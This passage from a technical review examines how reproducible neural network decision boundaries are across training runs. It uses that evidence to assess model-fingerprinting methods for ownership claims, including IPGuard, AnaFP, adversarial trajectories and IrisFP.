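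Matching two networks' starting values more closely does not seem to make their boundaries identical. In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025), Ly and Gong trained pairs of networks from closer and closer starting values, on MNIST digits with half the labels corrupted. The share of inputs on which the pairs disagreed levelled off at about 2.9 per cent instead of falling to zero. The calculations ran on a CPU and were exactly repeatable, so rounding noise was not the cause.

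Ly and Gong suggest that every random start has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome. They proved the conditions for this only in a network with four weights, and offer it as a possible explanation in larger networks. Smaller learning rates made the outcomes repeatable, but the networks then fitted their training data less well.

### When training is most sensitive

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when the sensitivity occurs during training. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen moment, made two copies and changed the weights of one copy slightly. They then finished training both copies in exactly the same way, with the same pictures in the same order. Without the change, the copies finished with identical weights, so any difference at the end had to come from the change.

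Their main measure of the difference was the loss barrier. Write θ and θ′ for the complete lists of weights of the two networks, and ℓ for the loss on the training data. The barrier is

B = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)]

To compute the barrier, one mixes the two networks weight by weight in varying proportions and measures the loss of each mixture. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. If both networks have a loss of 0.13 and the worst mixture, halfway between them, has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.5 − 0.13 = 1.37. A barrier near zero means that the networks lie in the same low-loss region, called a basin, while a high barrier means that a ridge of higher loss lies on the straight path between them.

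Kwok and colleagues found that changing a network at its random start by 0.01 per cent of the size of its weights reliably produced a large barrier. Altering one weight was enough, even though that change was much smaller than the hardware's usual rounding noise. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training (about 125 of 25,000 steps). Halfway through training, only changes of around 10 per cent of the weights' initial scale produced any barrier.

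Networks were more stable at the start when they were wider and shallower, or when their learning rate rose more gradually in the early steps. Combining the two changes helped further but did not remove the barriers.

Other results make the end of the sensitive period look less abrupt. Summers and Dinneen trained some networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes before allowing random variation, and the final accuracies still varied almost as much. This need not conflict with the result from Kwok and colleagues, who made a single change, whereas Summers and Dinneen's random variation continued until the end of training. Accuracy can also vary between networks in the same basin.

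Networks that have already been trained on another task are much more stable. Kwok and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned copies of it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from the fully trained network, the barriers were 0.00 to two decimal places for changes of up to 1 per cent of the initial scale. A network of the same design that started from random weights had large barriers.

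A fingerprint can survive fine-tuning partly because the thief starts from a trained network, and the copy is likely to stay in that network's loss basin. Honest developers who fine-tune the same public network may also share a basin, which makes it harder to choose a threshold for detecting theft.

Longer training beforehand does not always bring more stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, on five tasks, and on two of them the version trained longest beforehand had the largest barriers. They saw a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems.

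### Why distant weights can give the same predictions

It is tempting to compare two networks by the distance between their weights, but a large distance does not imply different predictions. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons that computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

which equals the absolute value of x. The neurons have incoming weights 1 and −1. If we swap the neurons, the weights become −1 and 1, and the distance between the two lists of weights is about 2.8. The function is still exactly the same.

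The swap also shows that two networks can make the same predictions and still have a high barrier between them. Halfway between the two versions, both incoming weights are zero, the network outputs 0 for every input, and the loss is high. Kwok and colleagues therefore searched for a reordering of neurons that would bring their diverged networks closer together. The reordering they found did not lower the barriers, and the outputs of the last hidden layers also differed. They concluded that the networks had probably learned different functions, though a better search might still find a reordering that lowers the barriers.

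Weights can also move far apart without any barrier. In the fine-tuning experiment on CIFAR-10, the copies from the fully trained network ended 38 to 40 apart. The distance was almost the same whether the initial change was 0.001 per cent or 1 per cent of the initial scale.

Two networks with a loss barrier of zero between them can still label individual inputs differently, so a shared basin makes a match more likely but does not guarantee it. The only way to determine whether the suspect model matches is to check its answers.

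### Initialisation, data order and hardware noise

Two independent training runs usually differ in more than their starting weights. The software shuffles the training pictures and often crops or mirrors them at random. Graphics processors (GPUs) can also add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. To separate these influences, researchers vary one and hold the others fixed.

Summers and Dinneen did this with their 14-layer network. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with a 32-layer network in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images on which two trained networks disagreed.

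| What varied between runs | Summers and Dinneen | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 10.7% | 7.96% |
| Initialisation only | 10.7% | 7.87% |
| Data order only | 10.6% | 5.74% |
| Hardware noise only | 10.5% | 3.7% |

In the right-hand column, "data order" includes the random changes to the pictures. The first three figures in that column come from CPUs, where identical settings gave identical networks and therefore no disagreement. The last figure comes from GPUs.

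In both experiments, a new initialisation alone produced almost as much disagreement as all the sources together. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, any other source that changed the weights at all also had almost the full effect by itself. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiment, networks that shared their starting weights disagreed about a quarter less often than networks that shared nothing (5.74 against 7.96). The experiment had only five runs per setting, but the gap is about ten times the reported uncertainty of either figure.

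The length of training may also matter. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to distinguish two CIFAR-10 categories and compared their logit gaps (the difference between the two logits). After two passes through the data, networks that differed only in initialisation were more alike than networks that differed in data order or in their sample of training pictures. After 50 passes, this measure no longer clearly separated these sources of variation.

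No single source of randomness dominated in experiments on other kinds of model either. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the spread in final loss among language models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both initialisation and data order varied, 0.0076 when only initialisation varied and 0.0072 when only data order varied. Each figure is based on only five models.

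Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) studied image generators in *The FID Lottery*. Training these generators adds fresh random noise at every step. They measured the spread of a standard picture-quality score across training runs. Varying the initialisation alone reproduced 67 per cent of the full spread, varying the data order 51 per cent and varying the training noise 77 per cent. These percentages do not add up to 100 because the effects overlap. Hardware noise moved the weights apart by 5 to 6 per cent of their size but hardly changed the score. However, the score describes a set of 50,000 pictures, so it could miss differences between individual ones.

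The effect of an initialisation also seems to depend on the data order it is paired with. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) combined ten initialisations with ten data orders and measured how well each resulting model performed after fine-tuning. An initialisation that did well with its original data order did no better than others when paired with new orders (correlation −0.12), though each combination was run only once.

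Most of these experiments measured performance or labels on ordinary data, whereas a fingerprint uses unusual inputs. In the two-weight example, the order of the training data can't change w₂, so two runs from the same start have the same boundary whatever the order. If large networks behave similarly, initialisation should matter more at boundary points than on ordinary pictures. The limited evidence on unfamiliar inputs does not support this. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that initialisation and data order had about equal influence on accuracy on such inputs, and that neither affected accuracy on familiar ones.

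Initialisation played a larger role in experiments on inherited preferences, at least in some models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained a "teacher" language model to favour a particular animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained "student" models on the numbers and checked whether the students preferred the animal more strongly than every control model did. The table gives the results for Pythia, a family of small language models.

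| What teacher and student had in common before this training | Runs in which the student exceeded every control |
|---|---|
| Initialisation and data order | 97% |
| Initialisation only | 47% |
| Data order only | 16% |
| Neither | 19% |

The student picked up the preference much more easily when it shared the teacher's initialisation. With a shared initialisation, using the same data order raised the figure from 47 to 97 per cent, but data order made little difference without one. Some students acquired the preference without a shared initialisation, so a new one doesn't rule out inheritance. In a set of OLMo models, a shared initialisation helped only when teacher and student had earlier been trained on the same text. The figure was then 86 per cent with a shared initialisation and 48 per cent without one. When the text differed, it was 37 per cent either way.

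B's defence assumes that its random start was different from A's. Both companies use the same published design and might also use the same public code, data and seed. On CPUs with identical settings, B would then get an exact duplicate of A's network and match it on every test point without having copied anything. On GPUs the two networks would diverge somewhat, but in the experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, networks with the same start disagreed on fewer than half as many pictures as networks with different starts. A court would need to know which seed each company used before treating a match as evidence of theft.

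## How much retrained models agree and disagree

Published measurements differ on how much of a network's decision boundary returns when the same design is trained again from a new random start, but they can both be right because the two teams took their points from different places. Cao and colleagues found that IPGuard's matching rates for retrained networks never exceeded 9 per cent, and concluded that such networks have "substantially different classification boundaries". In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) found "strong similarities" between runs, with agreement above 80 per cent for a common design.

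### Agreement between photographs

Somepalli and colleagues compared boundaries on flat slices through the space of possible images. To make a slice, they picked three random CIFAR-10 training images and took the plane that passes through all three. Points between the images are blends of them, and the slice extends slightly beyond. The researchers submitted 2,500 points from each slice to two networks and counted the points to which both gave the same label. The reproducibility score is the average share over 500 slices:

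R(θ₁, θ₂) = average over slices S of [number of points x in S with f(x; θ₁) = f(x; θ₂)] / 2,500

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks, and f(x; θ) is the label that a network with weights θ gives to x. A score of 1 means the two networks give the same label at every sampled point. Scores near zero are unlikely for competent networks, because both will usually label the three training images correctly and agree on the area around them.

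The table gives the scores for pairs of runs that shared a design and a training method. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small batch of images, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an addition to such methods that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Design | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM | Test accuracy with SGD |
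|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 83.74% | 87.22% | 95.30% |
| VGG | 81.19% | 80.92% | 84.21% | 93.13% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.04% |
| Vision transformer | 69.55% | 75.13% | 75.19% | 75.49% |

ResNet-18 and VGG are convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. The vision transformer and MLP-Mixer cut the image into patches and combine information across them. The two convolutional designs were more accurate and more reproducible, but accuracy doesn't fully explain the ranking, because MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the vision transformer but less reproducible.

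Adding SAM raised the score for every design, though only by 0.06 points for the vision transformer. Somepalli and colleagues describe SGD as more reproducible than Adam, but their scores show this for only two of the four designs. They give no margins of error, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

Wider networks, which have more filters in each layer, agreed more from run to run. The widest one tested, a residual network with 30 times the basic number of filters, had the highest score. But when Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 and gave 20 per cent of the training images wrong labels, very narrow networks were reproducible as well as very wide ones. The score fell sharply at about a sixth of the standard width, where the network is barely large enough to fit most of its training labels. Its regions broke into many small fragments that differed from run to run.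 Such a network would have a very distinctive boundary, but few owners would want one, because test error also peaks at that width.

The networks agreed less often at points between photographs than on the photographs themselves. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that the share of test images on which two networks disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, since at least one network must be wrong wherever they disagree. Two ResNet-18 networks with 95.30 per cent accuracy can therefore disagree on at most 9.4 per cent of test images, but they disagreed at about 16 per cent of the points on the slices.

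### Why retrained networks still fail IPGuard's test

Suppose we gradually blend a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a lorry 18 units away. A's network changes its label from "cat" to "lorry" after 9 units and B's after 9.9, so the networks agree on 95 per cent of the line between the photographs. But if A places a test point at 9.5, 0.5 units beyond its own network's boundary, B's network still labels it "cat". A hundred test points placed this way on a hundred such lines would give a matching rate of zero.

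The distance of 18 units is realistic for two CIFAR images. It is measured in the same way as IPGuard's changes, as a root sum of squares on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An all-black image and an all-white one are about 55 apart, the maximum, and two photographs whose values typically differ by a third of the brightness range are about 18 apart. IPGuard's average change on CIFAR-100, which takes the original picture past the boundary, is 1.29, or 7 per cent of the distance between two such photographs.

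The decision boundary can be even closer to an image. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a CIFAR-10 network label it differently. Changes of length 0.25 lowered the network's accuracy from 95.25 to 1.91 per cent. IPGuard's changes are longer, partly because it usually targets the least likely label and goes some way past the boundary.

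If B's boundary were as likely to lie before A's as after it, B would match on about half of the test points, as Le Merrer and colleagues assumed for frontier stitching. The retrained networks matched on far fewer, so a small shift in the boundary can't be the whole explanation. The likely reason is the direction in which IPGuard searches. A slice contains only two of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR image can change, and the positions of three photographs determine which two. IPGuard can move through all 3,072 and follows the slope of A's logits, so it tends to find a direction in which A's boundary is unusually close. B's boundary is not especially likely to be close in the same direction, so B's network will usually still classify the image as "cat".

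This also means that A's network is the odd one out on its own test points. Cao and colleagues reported how often each retrained network matched the protected model, but not how often the retrained networks matched one another. The retrained networks probably agreed on most of the points, because they were accurate and the points were slightly altered photographs. If B made a fingerprint in the same way, B's network would be the one that disagreed with the majority, including A's.

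Cao and colleagues also tested the same 50 retrained networks on points made in another way. On CIFAR-10, the networks matched A on 0 to 9 of IPGuard's 100 points, but on 6 to 66 of the points made with the fast gradient sign method, which tend to lie farther past A's boundary. A matching rate therefore depends on the test points as well as the two networks, so it can't serve as a general measure of how similar two boundaries are.

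Somepalli and colleagues found almost no decision boundaries in slices through images of pure noise. One convolutional network labelled all such images "bird", and a vision transformer labelled them "frog" or "automobile". Two networks could therefore agree on almost all noise images or almost none, depending on which labels each tends to assign.

*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* mainly found that training the same design twice produces similar decision boundaries. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* nevertheless cites it for the observation that boundaries are "highly model-specific, even across models trained on the same dataset". That description fits networks of different families, since Somepalli and colleagues found clear differences between convolutional networks, vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and fully connected networks trained on the same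 images. B's defence concerns a second run of the same design, so tests on boundary points, such as IPGuard's tests of 50 retrained networks, give the claim better support.

### Twenty networks and one set of photographs

Retrained networks also disagree on ordinary photographs. In *Seeds Don't Lie*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2022) trained 20 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for ten passes through the data. The networks had the same design and differed only in their random seed. At least two of the 20 gave different labels on 70.4 per cent of the 10,000 test images. This figure looks far too high to fit with those from the other studies.

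The 70.4 per cent figure counts every image on which the twenty networks were not unanimous, so an average pair disagreed on fewer images than that. Twenty networks form 190 pairs. If 19 networks label an image "cat" and one labels it "dog", the image counts as a disagreement, but only 19 of the 190 pairs, or 10 per cent, disagree on it. If every disputed image had split the networks this way, an average pair would have disagreed on only 7 per cent of the test set. More even splits would give a higher rate, so the published count only places the average pair's rate somewhere between about 7 and 58 per cent.

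The number of disputed images also depends on how many networks are compared, because adding a network can create new disputes but can't remove existing ones. Suppose each network independently departs from the usual label on 5 per cent of images. Two networks then disagree on about 10 per cent of images, but with 20 networks, at least one departs from the usual label on 64 per cent.

Shams and colleagues also counted the images that exactly one of the 20 networks got wrong. These made up 9.96 per cent of the test set, which is an average of about 0.5 per cent, or 50 images, per network. That might be enough for a fingerprint, and they went on to build an ownership test from such errors. But a twenty-first network might make some of the same mistakes, and an owner who has trained 19 rivals can't know which ones.

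These small, lightly trained networks probably made more errors than a commercial classifier would. A more accurate network makes fewer errors that could be unique to it, which is one reason to look for unusual answers near the decision boundary instead of among ordinary pictures.

### Disagreement between an average pair

Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, defined a measure that does describe the typical pair. Their algorithm decision boundary variability is the probability that two training runs give different labels to the same input:

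AV = average over inputs x and pairs of runs θ, θ′ of 1[f(x; θ) ≠ f(x; θ′)]

The bracket equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they agree. The measure is the same kind of disagreement rate that Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured on test photographs, but Lei and colleagues used synthetic pictures. They trained an image generator for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, produced 100,000 pictures with each, and compared ten runs of every design and training method. The pictures need no correct labels, because the measure only compares the networks' labels with each other.

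Wide residual networks had lower variability than ResNet-18 or VGG-16, consistent with the slices. Using more training images, training for longer, and randomly cropping and mirroring the images also made runs more alike. In nearly every comparison, variability rose and fell with test error.

Lei and colleagues prove that part of this link is unavoidable. For a given input, let p be the share of runs that give the correct label. Two random runs agree on the correct label with probability p², so they agree on some label with at least that probability. Averaged over all inputs, the probability of agreement is 1 − AV, and it can't be smaller than the square of the average accuracy. This gives

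average error ≥ 1 − √(1 − AV)

Disagreement between runs sets a minimum for their average error. If runs disagree on 8 per cent of inputs, for example, their average error must be at least 4.1 per cent. A high error does not imply disagreement, because the networks may all make the same mistakes.

Accurate networks for the same task have to agree on most ordinary inputs, so high agreement on those inputs doesn't by itself show that one was copied. If A and B both sell classifiers that are 99 per cent accurate on the same test images, the two classifiers agree on at least 98 per cent of those images, whether or not B copied A's.

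B might also have trained on only part of A's data. Lei and colleagues trained new networks on the most informative share of the training set and compared them with networks trained on the full set. Disagreement fell quickly as the share grew, and faster when the full set was larger. An honest rival with a well-chosen part of a large dataset can therefore train a network whose labels nearly match those of a network trained on all of it.

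Successful training methods generally make runs more alike, but adversarial training was an exception. It adds deliberately altered images to the training data, with their correct labels, to push the boundary away from the training images. Lei and colleagues found that it lowered test accuracy and increased the variability between runs. The boundary can therefore be farther from the training images and still vary more in position from one run to the next.

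### Similar shape, different position

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's distance and curvature around individual test images. For each image, they looked for the direction in which the boundary was closest, then for the closest at right angles to the first, and so on. In CIFAR-10 networks, they found 50 such directions for each of 100 test images, and the distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter, with a much stronger effect than the choice between two residual designs.

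To test whether the random initialisation mattered, Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks with five different seeds. The distances around a single image varied less between seeds than distances varied between images for a single seed. They therefore used only one seed for each CIFAR-10 network. Classifying MNIST digits is much easier than classifying photographs, so this result is weak evidence about networks trained on photographs.

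Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, seem to have found the reverse. They trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seed, all about 99.4 per cent accurate. For each of 100 digits, a program tried to prove that no change of at most 0.007 per pixel could alter the label. It succeeded for 54.3 per cent of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. However, the program was limited to five minutes per digit, and a failed proof does not show that a boundary is near. The results may vary because some networks are harder to analyse, even if their boundaries are equally far away.

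Even if the distances were identical for every seed, a fingerprint could still distinguish the networks. In the two-weight example from the previous section, A's boundary is the line x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 0. Another run might start and end with w₂ = −0.8, which gives the line x₁ − 0.8x₂ = 0. Both boundaries are straight and pass at a distance of 0.78 from the training input (1, 0), so they have the same curvature and the same distance from that input. But at A's test point (1, −1.4), A's score is −0.12 and the other network's is 2.12, so they give opposite labels.

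## How far from the boundary a test point should lie

Suppose company A changes a cat photograph step by step in the direction that soonest makes its network classify it as a lorry. The label changes from "cat" to "lorry" after 0.5 units in A's network, after 0.42, 0.49, 0.53 and 0.61 units in four altered copies of it, and after 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6 units in four independent models. The table shows how many of the copies and independent models classify the test point as a lorry, and so match A's network, if A places the point at various distances from the photograph.

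| Distance of the test point | Copies that match | Independent models that match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.80 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1.50 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 3.00 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

At a distance of 0.51, the test point is so close to A's boundary that the boundaries of half the copies have shifted past it. At 3.00, every network agrees with A, so a match cannot distinguish a copy from any other network. The point should lie somewhere in between, and the right distance varies between photographs.

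These numbers are invented, but IPGuard found the same pattern in experiments with k, the lead in logits that the new label must reach. When Cao and colleagues raised k from small values, the matching rates of copies rose faster than those of independent models. At large values of k, the rates of independent models rose faster, presumably because the copies already matched on nearly every point.

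Their ImageNet results show that points right next to the boundary, such as those made with the iterative sign method, are fragile. A copy with all its layers fine-tuned matched the original on 39 of 100 such points, and a copy with one sixteenth of its filters removed matched on 2. On IPGuard's points, the same two copies matched on 100 and 99. The two methods also search in different ways, so distance may not explain the whole gap.

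### Calculating the limits

*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* calculates a separate range of distances for each test point, instead of using one k found by trial and error. Its method, AnaFP, starts from a training image x that A's network classifies correctly by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10, the logit for the correct label must exceed every other logit by at least 8. A then runs the Carlini-Wagner search to find δ, the smallest change that gives the image a different label. The image x + δ lies on A's boundary. A stretches the change by a factor τ, greater than 1, and uses

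x* = x + τδ

as the test point, together with the label that its own network gives there. If the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, is 0.5 and τ is 1.6, the test point lies 0.8 units from the photograph and 0.3 beyond the boundary.

AnaFP accepts a value of τ only if

1 + 2ε/(c‖δ‖) < τ < m/(2L‖δ‖)

The lower limit is there to keep copies matching, and the upper limit to keep independent models from matching. The symbols have these meanings:

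- ε is the most that any alteration of A's network changes any logit at x*.
- c is the slope at the boundary, meaning how fast the new label's lead over the old one grows per unit of distance in the steepest direction.
- m is the smallest lead that the correct label has in any independent model at the original image x.
- L is the most that an independent model's logits change per unit of distance between x and x*. The change is the root sum of squares over all the logits.

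To derive the lower limit, let G be the lead of "lorry" over "cat" at the test point in A's own network. In a copy, the logit for "lorry" may be lower by up to ε and the logit for "cat" higher by up to ε, which leaves a lead of at least G − 2ε. The logit for "lorry" therefore remains the higher of the two if G is greater than 2ε. On the boundary the lead is zero, and the test point lies (τ − 1)‖δ‖ beyond it. Because δ is the shortest way to the boundary, it points in the direction in which the lead grows fastest, so G is approximately c(τ − 1)‖δ‖. The lower limit is the value of τ at which this equals 2ε.

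This part of the argument relies on the lead growing linearly, but the slope may change beyond the boundary. It also compares "lorry" only with "cat", so a copy could satisfy the condition and still output "dog".

The upper limit on τ comes from considering an independent model that gives "cat" a lead of at least m at the original photograph. The test point is τ‖δ‖ away, so each logit changes by at most Lτ‖δ‖. At worst, the logit for "cat" falls by that amount and another rises by it, leaving a lead of m − 2Lτ‖δ‖. If τ is less than m/(2L‖δ‖), this lead is positive, so the model still outputs "cat" and does not match.

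If ‖δ‖ = 0.5, c = 8, ε = 0.6, m = 6 and L = 3, the lower limit on τ is 1 + 1.2/4 = 1.3 and the upper limit is 6/3 = 2. Multiplying both by ‖δ‖ gives distances from the photograph of 0.65 and 1.0. If the independent models' logits change faster, with L = 5, the upper limit drops to 6/5 = 1.2. This is below the lower limit, so no τ satisfies both and A discards the photograph.

The upper limit is stricter than it needs to be. L bounds the combined change in all the logits, so two of them can't both change by the full Lτ‖δ‖. The difference between two logits can change by at most √2Lτ‖δ‖, not 2Lτ‖δ‖. With √2 in place of 2, the upper limit for L = 5 would be about 1.7, and A could keep the photograph.

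When valid values of τ exist, A still has to choose one. The lower limit depends on τ, because ε is the change in the logits at the test point, which moves with τ. AnaFP therefore tries 500 evenly spaced values and picks the one farthest from its nearer limit. If the limits stayed fixed at 1.3 and 2, that value would be the midpoint, 1.65.

### Why the limits are no longer guarantees

The upper limit would rule out every false match if m and L covered all independent models that anyone could train. A can't measure them all, so it estimates m and L from six independent models and ε from six derived ones. Even if the six independent models are representative, the next honest competitor's model may have a smaller lead than any of them. The estimate of L also covers only part of the path from x to the test point. AnaFP compares the logits at x and at the boundary point x + δ, but the test point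 lies farther out, where the logits may change faster.

Even for these few models, the strictest estimates are impractical because hardly any photograph meets the conditions they set. AnaFP therefore uses quantiles. Only about a tenth of the independent models fall below the 0.1 quantile of m, and the 0.5 quantile is the median. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results as the conditions became looser.

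| Quantile used for m | Quantile used for L | Valid test points | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The main CIFAR-10 experiment used the medians, so about half of the independent models in the pool have a smaller lead than the formula assumes, and about half have logits that change faster than it assumes. A model that breaks these assumptions may still answer "cat", because the limits describe a worst case. The test can therefore work well even at settings that provide no guarantee.

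The owner still needs trial and error, now to choose quantiles instead of k. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* recommends starting with strict quantiles and relaxing them until 20 to 100 valid points remain. The owner can at least do this by counting points, without knowing how well the test will perform on future suspects.

### How well AnaFP separates copies from independent models

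The experiments covered four datasets. The protected model was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a fully connected network for MNIST. For PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures stored as graphs, it was a network designed for graphs. For each task, the test set held 120 derived and 120 independent models, none of them from the reference pools. The derived models came from six alterations with 20 variants each: pruning, fine-tuning, distillation, adversarial training, fine-tuning after pruning, and fine-tuning after adding random noise to the weights.

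The comparison included several methods besides IPGuard and the shared-mistakes method of Godinot and colleagues. UAP looks for a single change that alters the label of many images. MarginFinger and GMFIP each train a second network to generate test images, and MarginFinger also controls their distance from the boundary. Adversarial trajectories use chains of images instead of single images. The table gives the AUC of each method.

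| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST | PROTEINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.926 |
| Adversarial trajectories | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.887 | – |
| UAP | 0.850 | 0.806 | 0.906 | – |
| GMFIP | 0.814 | 0.781 | 0.892 | – |
| Shared mistakes | 0.723 | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| IPGuard | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.636 |
| MarginFinger | 0.671 | 0.630 | 0.653 | – |

AnaFP's lead over IPGuard was largest for copies whose boundary had moved but whose weights still came from A. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUC of 0.979 for fine-tuned copies and 0.983 for adversarially trained ones, compared with 0.741 and 0.616 for IPGuard. AnaFP still had trouble telling distilled copies from independent models. At one threshold it flagged 80 per cent of the distilled copies but also 22 per cent of the independent models, and on CIFAR-100 its AUC for distilled copies was only 0.596.

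Several variants of AnaFP tested whether the choice of τ matters. Choosing the valid τ closest to either limit worked slightly less well than choosing one in the middle. Results were worse when every point had the same gap in probability between its top two labels, much as IPGuard gives every point the same k. They were worse still when every point was placed exactly at the lower limit, or every point at the upper one, without checking that the range was valid. This is good evidence for setting the distance point by point, though the variants also differ in which photographs they discard.

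The starting image matters for the same reason. Photographs where the correct label led by less than 2.5 produced no valid test points, those with leads between 2.5 and 5 produced three, and those with leads of 5 or more produced 57. An image that is easy for A's network to classify is usually easy for other networks too, which makes m larger and raises the upper limit.

AnaFP took 33 minutes to make a fingerprint for a ResNet-18, not including the time to train the reference models. IPGuard took about one minute.

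### Chains of images across several boundaries

An owner can also spread test images over a range of distances instead of choosing one. In *United We Stand, Divided We Fall* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues build adversarial trajectories, which are chains of images that start at a photograph and cross the boundary in steps. Each step moves the image toward a target label, using a method like the fast gradient sign method. The software adjusts the step sizes until the label changes at exactly the planned step. Before the boundary, it makes each step roughly a tenth shorter than the last, so the images lie closer together near the boundary. On the far side, it repeats the step sizes in reverse.

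The chain then moves from that point toward another label, and so on. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, each trajectory had ten target labels and four images per label, or 40 images in all. A suspect matches a trajectory if it labels fewer than half of the images differently from A's network. A slight shift in the boundary changes the labels of only the nearest images, so a copy can still match.

A trajectory between only two labels was not enough, and could do worse than UAP's single points. Detection on the two CIFAR datasets became nearly perfect once the trajectory passed through more than six labels. The first images in a trajectory are almost identical to the original photograph, so any competent network will label them correctly. Later images have passed through several of A's label regions, and an independent model is unlikely to give the same sequence of labels.

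Xu and colleagues tested 50 altered copies and 50 independent models on CIFAR-10. The copies' average match rate for each type of alteration ranged from 61 per cent of trajectories, for adversarial training, to 96 per cent. Among independent models, those with A's design and training data but a different initialisation matched most often, on 14 per cent. The next table gives the AUC and the share of copies caught when at most 1 per cent of independent models are wrongly flagged as copies.

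| Method | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-100 | AUC, ImageNet | Copies caught, CIFAR-10 | Copies caught, CIFAR-100 | Copies caught, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| UAP | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 76% | 77% | 46% |
| IPGuard | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 30% | 43% | 27% |

A single false alarm among 50 independent models is a rate of 2%, so these tests can't establish a false alarm rate as low as 1%. The trajectories also had the advantage of more queries. A hundred trajectories of 40 images each require 4,000 queries, while the single-point methods made one test image from each of 100 photographs.

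In this experiment, retrained networks with A's design and data matched on 63 per cent of IPGuard's points, which is troubling for B. In the original experiment, none matched on more than 9 per cent. A larger k is one possible reason for the difference. An owner who places the points too far from the boundary can accuse people whose networks differ from the owner's only in their random start.

The trajectories worked less well on ImageNet after long fine-tuning. After 50 passes through the data, a copy with its last layer reset and all layers retrained matched on only 29 per cent of them. That was still above the highest rate for an independent model, 14 per cent, but the margin was much smaller than on CIFAR-10.

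Other researchers have not reproduced the perfect scores. In the AnaFP comparison, trajectories had an AUC of 0.742 for adversarially trained copies on CIFAR-10. In its later IrisFP experiments, the same research group measured an AUC of only 0.025 for trajectories, with the same kind of copy and the same protected design. An AUC that low means the copies nearly always matched less often than independent models did. Those experiments allowed each method only 200 queries, enough for five trajectories of 40 images, which may explain part of the drop.

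### Groups of images near a common meeting point

In IrisFP, Geng and colleagues change the location of the test points as well as their distance from the boundary. They look for images near where all the labels, rather than just two, are equally probable. For a task with C labels, they alter a training image until the network gives the target label a probability of about 1/C + b and divides the rest equally among the other labels. With ten labels and b = 0.2, the target gets 0.30 and each of the others about 0.08.

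The argument for this location is that it can leave a wider gap between the top two labels. If the winning label has a probability of 0.55 and a single rival has all the rest, the gap is 0.10. If nine rivals share the rest equally, each has 0.05 and the gap is 0.50, so an alteration has to change the scores more before another label wins. The parameter b has the same role as k in IPGuard, and moderate values worked best.

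From each image found in this way, the software makes a group of nearly identical images, each changed slightly to make A's network give it a randomly chosen label. An independent model may match one of the network's answers by accident but is less likely to match most of them.

A then runs all the groups on nine derived and nine independent reference models. For each group it compares the average matching rate of the derived models, μ_D, with that of the independent ones, μ_I, relative to the spread within each set:

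d = (μ_D − μ_I) / √((σ_D² + σ_I²)/2)

Here σ_D and σ_I are the standard deviations. IrisFP keeps the 40 groups with the highest d and gives each its own threshold:

θ = (μ_D/σ_D + μ_I/σ_I) / (1/σ_D + 1/σ_I)

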